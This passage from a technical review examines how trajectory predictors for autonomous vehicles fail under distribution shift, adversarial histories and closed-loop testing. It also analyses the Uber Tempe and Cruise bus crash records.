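The team then made four altered versions of the data, each with a different group of agents deleted: all irrelevant agents, all relevant agents, all stationary agents, or as many randomly chosen irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones. The predictors forecast the ego vehicle's path. The table gives errors in metres, and "all" marks models trained to forecast every agent instead of only the ego vehicle.

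| Predictor | minADE, full scene | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Mean absolute change, irrelevant deleted | Mean absolute change, relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| MultiPath++ (all) | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| SceneTransformer (all, separate forecasts) | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
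| SceneTransformer (all, joint forecasts) | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 0.207 |

Roelofs and colleagues' main result is that deleting irrelevant agents changed minADE by 25% to 38%. This figure is the mean absolute change per scene divided by the original error, so it includes both improvements and deteriorations. If one scene's error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 m and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m, the average error is unchanged but the mean absolute change is 0.2 m. Forecasts improved in 43% of the scenes, and the average error rose by only 2% to 8%.

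The average errors also show that the predictors distinguish relevant from irrelevant agents to some extent. Deleting the relevant agents raised the average error by 8% to 13%, although they are a small minority. Deleting the same number of irrelevant agents raised it by at most 1%.

The rare large changes are more worrying. Most scenes changed by no more than 0.1 m, but some changed by over 1 m and a few by as much as 8 m. In one scene, deleting the irrelevant agents led MultiPath++ to forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. In another, SceneTransformer no longer forecast the turn that the ego vehicle made.

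The team proposes several causes. A MultiPath++ model trained for too long became more sensitive to the deletions, which suggests overfitting. Deleting more agents had a larger effect, perhaps because nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data. Some forecasts broke the road rules after the deletions, so the networks may use other cars to infer where the road goes, even though they also receive a map.

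Training with deletions helped a little. When the team dropped stationary agents at random during training, the mean absolute change for MultiPath++ (all) fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m, and its error on full scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Dropping neighbours of any kind reduced the mean change only to 0.209 m and raised the error on full scenes to 0.948 m. In a separate experiment, the team used the labels from about 30,000 scenes to drop only irrelevant agents. The mean change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 m, but only from 38% to 37% of the model's error, so most of the gain came from better overall accuracy.

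### Irrelevant agents can still carry information

Roelofs and colleagues define a robust model as one whose forecast for a driver stays the same when agents that don't influence that driver are removed. This is stricter than good forecasting requires, because those agents can still be evidence of what the driver will do.

For example, suppose every car in the next lane slows to 8 m/s because of roadworks that are not on the map. The ego vehicle will slow for the roadworks whatever those cars do, so a labeller could reasonably mark the cars as irrelevant. But their slowing is the best available sign of the roadworks, which are an unobserved cause of both the cars' tracks and the ego vehicle's future motion. Even a perfect predictor would therefore change its forecast if someone deleted those cars from its input.

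The labelling rules also leave out some real influences on the ego vehicle. If it is behind a queue of five cars, labellers must mark only the car directly ahead. But when the first car in the queue brakes, the ego vehicle can be forced to brake too within the eight-second forecast.

Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be justified, and the higher average errors could come from lost information or from unfamiliar, emptier scenes. Training a model entirely on scenes without the irrelevant agents would help to distinguish these causes, but the team's training runs dropped agents only occasionally. Deleting stationary agents reduced the error of the two SceneTransformer models trained on all agents, from 0.305 to 0.291 m and from 0.493 to 0.462 m, which suggests that including neighbours sometimes makes predictions worse.

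More recent predictors have similar problems. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) applied the CausalAgents deletions to MTR and a newer model, EDA, and report that the earlier findings generalise. They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each neighbour contributes to a forecast. A neighbour's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast's score when that neighbour is added to the scene, taken over all possible orders of adding the neighbours. For QEANet, a predictor for nuScenes, a few neighbours improved the forecast and many more made it worse. These effects nearly cancelled out, so forecasts were only slightly better with all the neighbours than with none.

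This doesn't prove that the second group is harmful in general, because the team used the recorded future to decide which neighbours helped. If neighbours only made small random changes to the forecast, about half would seem helpful in any one recording, and keeping only those would improve the score. Jost and colleagues also found that a neighbour's estimated contribution varied considerably between training runs, as it would if the changes were random.

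### Bending the road

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues altered the map instead of the traffic. They shifted the road sideways in scenes from Argoverse 1, starting 5 m ahead of the car, to create a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples.

In one of the team's example bends, a point s metres beyond the start moves sideways by 0.002s³ metres. After 10 m, a road that was originally straight has moved 2 m to the side and points about 31° away from its original direction. It then continues straight in that new direction. The bend's tightest radius, R, is about 13 m. A car can take this bend at up to √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7 here) and g is gravitational acceleration. That gives about 9 m/s, so the team slows any car whose recorded approach is faster.

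For each scene and predictor, a search tried 60 bends in the road and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. Among three predictors published in 2020, the share of scenes with at least one off-road point rose from 2% to 82% for DATF, from 1% to 63% for WIMP and from 1% to 66% for LaneGCN. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road throughout, so the bends were drivable.

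These percentages show how often a search can find at least one bend that makes a predictor fail, not how often the predictor fails on an unfamiliar road. If a predictor failed on 2% of altered roads, and its failures were independent, 60 attempts would still find a failure in 70% of scenes. Real failures are not independent, since 44% of the scenes that made DATF fail also made LaneGCN fail. The failure rate on a randomly chosen bend could still be far below 66%. The rate also depends on how sharp the bends are. When the team limited them to a ninth of their full strength, LaneGCN's rate was 8%.

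To check whether roads like those in their altered scenes exist, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 map sections, each 200 m square, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. For a given altered scene, they retrieved the ten most similar real sections and ran the predictor on them. They show forecasts leaving the road in all four places and examples where the predictor succeeded, but they give no failure rate. The maps contain no recorded traffic, so the check shows that similar roads exist but not how drivers approach them.

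Drivers usually brake or begin to steer before a sharp bend. The altered histories can be slower than the originals, but they don't include this preparation. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks neglect the map because, in most training scenes, a car's past motion already shows where it is going. Before a real bend, the driver's braking or steering would often provide some of that evidence.

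After further training on a mixture of original and altered scenes, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 46% of the searched scenes, down from 66%, with no loss of accuracy on the original scenes.

### Missing and faulty observations

Real perception systems lose tracks, detect pedestrians late and misjudge which way people are facing. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, tests three faults that the team had encountered when running predictors in a vehicle. The team removed the map, removed all but the latest observed point, or turned the latest heading by 90°. They then retrained each model on the original data plus an altered copy, which makes it possible to calculate the transfer loss. The table gives minADE in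 metres on Waymo's data.

| Predictor and fault | No fault | Fault | Fault, after retraining | Transfer loss | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, no map | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| MultiPath++, one point | 1.34 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| MultiPath++, wrong heading | 1.34 | 20.70 | 1.31 | 19.39 | −0.03 |
| MotionCNN, no map | 1.39 | 2.93 | 1.59 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
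| MotionCNN, one point | 1.39 | 3.96 | 1.75 | 2.21 | 0.36 |
| MotionCNN, wrong heading | 1.39 | 18.74 | 1.46 | 17.28 | 0.07 |

The heading error was by far the most damaging. These predictors rotate the whole scene to match the direction the road user is facing, so one wrong angle turns the map and every track. Both networks did worse than a constant-velocity rule, whose error was 8.83 m. Retraining removed almost all of the damage, but this was easy because the error was always exactly 90° and the network only had to learn to recognise two orientations. An unpredictable error might be much harder to correct.

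Retraining barely helped MultiPath++ when only one point was available, which suggests that the missing history contained information the model needed. However, MotionCNN had an error of 1.75 m after retraining, even though its single-point input doesn't include the road user's speed. MultiPath++ had an error of 2.40 m with the speed included. Some of its remaining error may therefore come from the model or its training rather than the missing history.

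Smaller reductions in history can also cause transfer loss. *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) reports a sudden, large drop in accuracy when a model receives even one time step fewer than in training. Xu and Fu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, measured a milder effect with AgentFormer on nuScenes. The model normally receives four steps, half a second apart, and the score is the average error of the best of five forecasts. The error was 1.86 m with four steps and 2.26 m with two. A model trained on two steps had an error of 2.02 m, so 0.24 m of the 0.40 m rise was transfer loss and 0.16 m came from the shorter history.

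Xu and Fu attribute the avoidable part to two features of the network. Transformers such as AgentFormer label each time step with a code for its position in the sequence, and shortening the history changes those codes. Shortening the history also changes the typical size and spread of the network's internal values, which the network rescales using settings learned from full histories. Their repair gives each history length its own codes and settings, and trains the network to make its short-history forecasts match its long-history ones. With two steps of history, one network repaired this way had an error of 1.92 m, lower than that of the model trained specifically for that length.

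### Curated and live tracks

Current models cope fairly well with ordinary sensor noise. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five predictors on Argoverse 2, including QCNet and the newer DeMo and DeMo++, which all rank near the top of its public leaderboard. All five were relatively robust to simulated noise that grows with distance from the ego vehicle's sensors. Earlier studies that they cite found that position noise of 0.2 to 0.5 m substantially degraded the performance of older networks.

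Errors in information from other vehicles degraded forecasts far more. A connected car can report objects that the ego vehicle cannot see, but it gives their positions relative to its own, so any error in its own location carries over to theirs. At high levels of this noise, forecast errors were up to six times as large. Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter limited the increase to a factor of four. Retraining on noisy data limited it to a factor of 1.2 at the noise levels used in training and 1.5 at higher ones, so much of the original increase was transfer loss.

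Salehi and colleagues added this noise to curated tracks, but live tracks have other faults. A tracker can swap the identities of two people who pass each other, which gives each of them part of the other's history. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that nearly all forecasting methods assume reliable tracks, yet most reported IDF1 scores, which measure how consistently a tracker keeps identities, are below 72%. *SHARP* (2026) simulated identity switches by removing links between observations of the same agent, and reports that its own predictor still worked well. Da Silva Martins (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, gives the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each observation is, so that it can rely less on doubtful ones.

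The direct test would be to run the same predictor on live and curated tracks of the same scenes. This is hard to score because a live system may miss a pedestrian, leaving no forecast whose error can be measured in metres. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a score that handles this by counting a forecast as correct only if both the initial detection and the final position are right. According to the survey, predictors can be significantly less accurate in deployment than on curated benchmarks.

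### Histories chosen to cause errors

Some researchers search for the small changes to a road user's past motion that cause the largest forecast error. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that predictors were generally vulnerable to such changes, which could make an automated vehicle brake hard. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) restricted the altered histories to motion that a real vehicle could produce. Errors still rose by more than 50% on ordinary metrics and by 37% on metrics that reflect the effect on planning.

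These results describe a worst case. A vehicle may be physically able to follow a track that almost no driver would produce by chance, so a 50% increase does not measure how often errors of that size occur in traffic. The predictors tested also date from 2022 or earlier. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) report on a defence that combined training on altered histories with other changes to the training data. It improved performance on altered histories by 46% and reduced performance on ordinary ones by 3%.

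*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) identified 17 papers on evaluating or improving robustness, and found that most altered the inputs and scored the results by distance error. It noted that these scores do not adequately show what an attack would do to the vehicle. *AdvDO* also connected the predictor to a planner, and in simulation the altered trajectory histories caused the automated vehicle to leave the road or hit other vehicles.

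## Tests in which the robot acts on its predictions

When a robot acts on a forecast, it moves and others respond, so the forecast affects the predictor's next input. Scoring forecasts against a recording leaves out this effect. In a closed-loop test, a planner calls the predictor several times a second and uses each new forecast to move a simulated vehicle.

### How one bad forecast leads to another

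Suppose an ego vehicle is joining a main road at 20 m/s. Another car in the target lane is 50 m behind it, travelling at 30 m/s. The predictor learned from drivers who usually make room, so it forecasts that this driver will slow to 20 m/s over the next three seconds, which would leave a gap of 35 m. The planner therefore chooses a gentle lane change that crosses the line after three seconds. For simplicity, we assume it doesn't revise that choice.

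The other driver holds 30 m/s, so the gap is only 20 m when the ego vehicle crosses the line. The driver takes a second to react, which shrinks the gap to 10 m, and must then brake at 6.25 m/s² to match the ego vehicle's speed with 2 m left. If the ego vehicle had crossed after one second, braking at 1.8 m/s² would have been enough.

The predictor's next input contains a car that has just braked hard and is now 2 m behind the ego vehicle, moving at 20 m/s. Perhaps one training scenario in 100 had a fast car approaching a merging one, but only one in 100,000 resembled this situation. The network has learned almost nothing about what a driver does next in this situation, so its second forecast is more likely to be wrong than its first.

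In an open-loop test, the first forecast would be off by 15 m after three seconds, and the next would start from the recorded scene, where a human had merged without trouble. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that scoring a single prediction against a recording cannot reveal compounding errors. The prediction collision rate has the same limitation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that in nuPlan, which is both a dataset and a simulator, learned planners did best in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones, where a scene can develop into a situation absent from the training data.

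### Forecast accuracy and driving quality

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense city traffic. The predictors ranged from the constant-velocity rule to the neural networks HiVT and LaneGCN. The learned predictors were trained on scenarios from the same simulator, so a change of dataset cannot explain the results.

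Each predictor ran with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO picks a velocity that avoids the forecast paths, while DESPOT searches many possible sequences of events and allows for uncertainty. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness over 50 scenarios.

Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between forecast error on recorded scenarios and driving quality. The changes in correlation they report imply coefficients of about 0.00 for the RVO planner and +0.65 for the DESPOT planner, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. When they measured forecast error during the simulated drives, the coefficients were about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. They attribute most of the mismatch to the feedback missing from recordings.

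With only eight predictors, a coefficient of −0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.89 to +0.30, so the evidence for DESPOT is weak. Poor driving may also make traffic abrupt and hard to predict, and so cause some of the forecast error rather than result from it.

Computing time also mattered, because DESPOT calls the predictor repeatedly during its search, so a slow predictor leaves less time to compare plans. The table gives driving scores with DESPOT, and higher scores are better.

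| Predictor | Seconds per forecast | Real time | Ten times as long to plan | Thirty times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |

When the robot had to plan in real time, the two simple rules did better than every network. When it had thirty times as long to plan, the recurrent network did slightly better than the constant-velocity rule, but HiVT and LaneGCN did not. Slow predictors would be at less of a disadvantage on faster hardware or with a planner such as RVO, which needs only one forecast per step.

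In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors under a change of dataset. They trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with smaller versions of each, on four datasets that did not include nuPlan, then ran them in nuPlan. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate responses to different possible paths and delayed choosing between them. The table gives minADE in metres, then nuPlan's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1.

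| Predictor | minADE, training datasets | minADE, nuPlan recordings | minADE, in simulation | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded futures (perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
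| Kinematic rules | 2.23–3.89 | 1.85–3.00 | 1.52–2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Moving to nuPlan's recordings raised the networks' errors only slightly, but in simulation their errors were about 50% higher than on those recordings. The simulated drives used 50 scenes chosen for close interactions, and the team attributes the rise mainly to the difficulty of these scenes. But the constant-velocity rule's minADE hardly changed, from 3.00 to 2.93 m, which suggests that motion in these scenes wasn't much harder to extrapolate. The ego vehicle's new positions may therefore have contributed to the rise. Scoring the predictors on the original recordings of the 50 scenes would separate the two effects.

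The choice of planner mattered at least as much as the forecasts. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes and scored no higher than the contingency planner did with simple kinematic rules. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini scored higher than MTR despite having 86% fewer parameters. Three scenes could account for the whole difference, because a collision sets a scene's score to zero, and MTR had four collisions while MTR-Mini had one.

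Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the single-path planner did badly with forecasts that changed sharply between updates. AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one step to the next as MTR's, and the planner kept switching between responses. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between the consistency of forecasts over time and driving quality. The two studies used different types of planners, which may explain the disagreement.

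*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, trained MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer on Waymo's data and ran them with the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. Lower forecast error correlated with lower driving scores (0.34 to 0.40 in magnitude), which seems at first to show that better forecasts make driving worse.

These correlations compare scenarios within each predictor, so they don't show that a vehicle would drive better with a less accurate predictor. In a traffic jam, for example, nobody moves far, which keeps forecast errors small but makes the drive slow. The components of the driving score fit this explanation. Lower average error was correlated with less efficient driving (about 0.3 in absolute value) but was almost unrelated to collisions (0.02 to 0.12). The study also included no models trained on nuScenes, so it cannot show how much the change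 of dataset affected the driving.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A forecast that is 3 m off matters more for a car about to cross the robot's path than for one driving away. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) propose scores that reflect this difference:

1. From recordings of human driving, the method learns a cost function C that adds up features a driver seems to care about.
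2. For each road user a, it calculates how much the cost would change if the forecast position ŷₐ moved slightly. The size of this gradient, ‖∂C/∂ŷₐ‖, measures the plan's sensitivity to that forecast.
3. It gives errors in sensitive forecasts more weight in the total.

Suppose the cost of being d metres from another car is 1/d. The cost's sensitivity to a small change in d is then 1/d², so an error about a car 5 m away gets 64 times the weight of the same error about a car 40 m away. But this weighting is reliable only for small errors. If the predictor places a car 40 m away when it will really be 5 m away, a weight calculated at the predicted position would give the mistake almost no importance.

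Weighting prediction errors by their relevance to the ego vehicle's plan recovers only part of what a recording leaves out. When Tran and colleagues counted only the road users who might affect that plan, the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving quality improved by 0.17 for the RVO planner and 0.20 for the DESPOT planner. Measuring errors during the simulated drives improved it by 0.77 and 1.16, respectively.

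Da and colleagues instead use a score that combines accuracy with the spread of the predicted paths. A classifier estimates how critical each scene is, and the score gives more weight to spread in critical scenes and to accuracy in calm ones. The score correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27, which corresponds to at most about 7% of the variation between scenarios. For scores applied directly to planners, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that safety-aware open-loop measures can track closed-loop results better than distance errors do but still rank some systems in the wrong order.

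### Unfamiliar roads in CARNOVEL

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, an early closed-loop test of distribution shift. Driving networks learned to imitate an autopilot in one town of the CARLA simulator, then had to drive through roundabouts, over hills and around turns at unusual angles, none of which had appeared in training.

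Two leading methods, Deep Imitative Models and Learning by Cheating, succeeded almost every time in CARLA's ordinary test, which used a second town. In CARNOVEL's roundabouts, Deep Imitative Models completed only 20% of drives and Learning by Cheating only 8%. A version of Learning by Cheating that received the simulator's true state instead of camera images completed none, so poor vision cannot be the only cause.

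Filos and colleagues' own method trains several networks, scores each plan by the lowest log-likelihood any network gives it, and chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose three networks give plan A log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −10, and all three give plan B −5. Plan A has the higher average, but the method chooses plan B because its lowest value is −5, compared with −10 for plan A. The method raised the success rate to 42% in roundabouts and to 87% on unusual turns, where Deep Imitative Models had a success rate of 74%.

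None of these networks had trained on roundabouts, so their success rates don't show how many failures such training would have prevented. The team also tested an adaptive version of its method, which collects demonstrations from the autopilot when its networks disagree and updates the networks as it goes. On the tasks where the original method had done worst, the adaptive version's success rate rose with more demonstrations, which suggests that some of the failures were transfer loss. *Fail2Drive* (2026) controls for location better by pairing each altered route in CARLA with an equivalent traffic situation at the same place without the alteration.

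### New cities and disturbed controls in Shift & Drift

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios. These include parking areas, unfamiliar junctions and many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own scenes. The team tested five existing planners without retraining them. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). The other three imitate human drivers, although PLUTO also applies rules to its output.

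The table gives results with replayed traffic. Scores are out of 100, and progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

| Planner | Score, familiar cities | Score, new cities | Progress, new cities | Scenarios without an at-fault collision, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99% | 100% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 89% |
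| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 86% |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 79% |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 89% |

Much of the loss came from vehicles that barely moved. PlanTF and PLUTO covered at least a fifth of the recorded driver's distance in only about 53% of the new scenarios. CaRL did so in 91%, with about as many collisions as PLUTO and PDM-Closed. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL benefited from practising recovery during training, but also note that its training reward closely matches nuPlan's scoring rules.

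The scores for familiar and new cities are not strictly comparable. The team loosened several limits for the new scenes because the recorded drivers' score fell to about 65 under the original ones. For example, they lowered the minimum time-to-collision from 1 second to 0.5. They also discarded scenes in which the recorded drive failed. No planner had trained in the new cities, and the team left separating the effects of layout, crowding and local driving habits to future work.

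A second set of tests disturbed the ego vehicle's steering and acceleration, either with independent errors at every step or with errors that faded over about half a second, which resemble the effect of a crosswind. The table gives scores in familiar cities at the strongest disturbance setting.

| Planner | No disturbance | Independent | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
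| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

Persistent errors did more harm than independent ones, even though they were typically about half as large with the team's settings. They push the car steadily off course, whereas independent errors partly cancel out. In one example, the Diffusion Planner's vehicle drifted from the centre of its lane into oncoming traffic over several seconds.

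Persistent disturbances lowered PlanTF's score by 11 points in the new cities, compared with 42 in familiar ones, and the Diffusion Planner's by 7 points instead of 37. The two kinds of shift therefore didn't amplify each other's effect on the scores, perhaps because a vehicle that hardly moves has little chance to drift.

CARNOVEL and Shift & Drift test planners rather than motion predictors. A low score may come from a bad forecast of what other people will do, a bad choice of path or an inability to recover, and neither test separates these causes. The results show that small control errors and unfamiliar streets can put the ego vehicle in positions that are rare in human driving data. A predictor that uses the ego vehicle's track would then receive unfamiliar inputs.

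Measuring how much the predictor contributes to a drop in driving performance requires changing the forecasts while keeping the planner fixed. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) does this in nuPlan by giving the same planners ordinary forecasts, the true futures or no forecasts. Repeating that comparison in familiar and new cities would show how much of the drop in new cities could be avoided with better forecasts.

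### Robots among pedestrians

A robot can change how the people around it move, but the ETH/UCY data, like many crowd recordings, show people walking with no robot present. Someone who would pass another pedestrian at arm's length may give a robot more room, stop to look at it, or step in front of it to see whether it brakes. For a predictor that treats the robot as one more pedestrian, this change in behavior is a conditional shift.

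Forecasts that are too cautious can also stop a robot altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. For example, a robot 0.6 m wide might be three seconds from meeting two people who are walking towards it in a corridor, with 1.5 m of free space between them. If the planner allows for each person moving sideways by up to 0.1 m per second, 0.9 m of the gap remains and the robot can pass. If it allows for 0.4 m per second, the two people's possible positions overlap and the planner finds no path.

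The people would probably have moved aside a little, but a forecast made without considering the robot's movement leaves this out. The gap in the forecast reopens as they come closer, because their predicted positions have less time to spread. In a steady stream of people, however, others are always three seconds away, so the robot may never start.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* recommends forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan, so that a planner can compare how people would respond to different actions. But if the model learned from people who readily make room, the planner may steer the robot towards people who won't.

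The low progress in Shift & Drift resembles freezing, and PlanTF failed to commit to moving forward during a right turn among many pedestrians. But those planners controlled cars, and because the test did not vary the width of the forecasts, it doesn't show that overly wide forecasts stopped them. The test also doesn't measure how people react to a robot, because nuPlan's pedestrians replay their recorded paths even when the simulated cars react.

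### Simulated road users are models too

Replayed traffic can't respond to anything that wasn't in the recording, so in the earlier merging example, a replayed car would drive into the back of the ego vehicle. nuPlan's reactive mode instead controls other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. IDM cars don't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, so the car in the merging example would brake only once the ego vehicle had entered its lane. Many human drivers would respond earlier, when they saw the indicator or the first sideways movement.

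The choice of traffic model can change how planners rank. In Shift & Drift's new cities, PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 with replayed traffic to 63.0 with IDM traffic, moving it from fourth place to second. The recorded driver's score fell from 90.7 to 71.6, because a replayed driver can't adapt to cars that no longer behave as they did in the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* warns that IDM traffic may favour planners that use the IDM formula.

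Simulated road users are more realistic in some respects when a learned model controls them. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) replaced IDM with SMART, a learned traffic model, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all of them scored lower overall, although many did better in lane changes and turns. In the most unusual scenes, learned planners failed abruptly, while rule-based ones still behaved reasonably.

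*Driving is a Game* (2025) found that the traffic model also affects comparisons between predictors. The constant-velocity rule predicted the next 0.1 seconds more accurately than the learned predictor LAformer with both kinds of traffic, but the rule's advantage was smaller with SMART.

A learned traffic model is also a motion predictor, so it too can fail in situations missing from its training data. After the late merge, the simulator would have to generate a driver's behaviour just after braking hard 2 m behind another car, and training data from ordinary traffic would include very few examples of this.

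## Crash and recall records of deployed vehicles

When an automated vehicle on a public road misjudges how something will move, the incident sometimes appears in official records. Manufacturers in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in Part 573 reports, and companies must also report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a few crashes in more depth. These records cover real streets and reactions, which simulators can only imitate, but the causes are harder to establish because nobody controlled the conditions.

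A wrong forecast is evidence of distribution shift only if a learned predictor made it and the situation was rare or missing in that predictor's training data. The error might instead have come from a faulty motion history supplied by the tracker, or from a hand-written rule that was wrong for ordinary traffic too.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph and had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

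NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system made its forecasts. The system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then usually assigned it a goal based on that label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. The system used the goal and the object's past positions to generate possible paths, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions recorded before the change. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as static. The table shows the labels and forecasts the system gave Herzberg.

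| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the Volvo's lane |
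| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving along the Volvo's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system always predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the Volvo's path. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after the impact.

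A correct forecast as late as 2.5 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, Herzberg was then about 48 m ahead, and a stop from 45 mph within the system's braking limits takes about 42 m. When the system recognised the emergency, she was only 22 m ahead.

The wrong forecasts appear to have come mainly from unstable labels and the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. If the system had kept one continuous track, even the constant-velocity rule would probably have forecast that she would cross into the Volvo's lane. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled Herzberg as one.

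Distribution shift may have affected the classifier's labels. People pushing bicycles across wide roads at night may have been rare in the data used to develop the classifier, but the NTSB's report doesn't describe those data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the road was dry and had working street lights, and bad weather was not a factor. The link between labels and goals looks like a hand-written rule, and the automation report doesn't establish that the path generator was a learned model.

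Other failures removed the protection a human driver should have provided. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its crews from two people to one.

Uber's engineers changed the system so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed. They also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, forecast that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the software included several changes, this test can't show how much keeping the past positions helped.

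### San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with a front and a rear section joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it. Once the bus had entered the car's lane, its rear section hid the front. The software inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so it forecast that the bus would keep going. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

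A forecast that assumes constant speed quickly becomes inaccurate when the vehicle ahead brakes. If a bus travelling at 8 m/s slows by 2 m/s every second, it covers 15 m in three seconds, but the forecast puts it 24 m ahead. A car following at an ordinary distance doesn't have enough room for a 9 m error.

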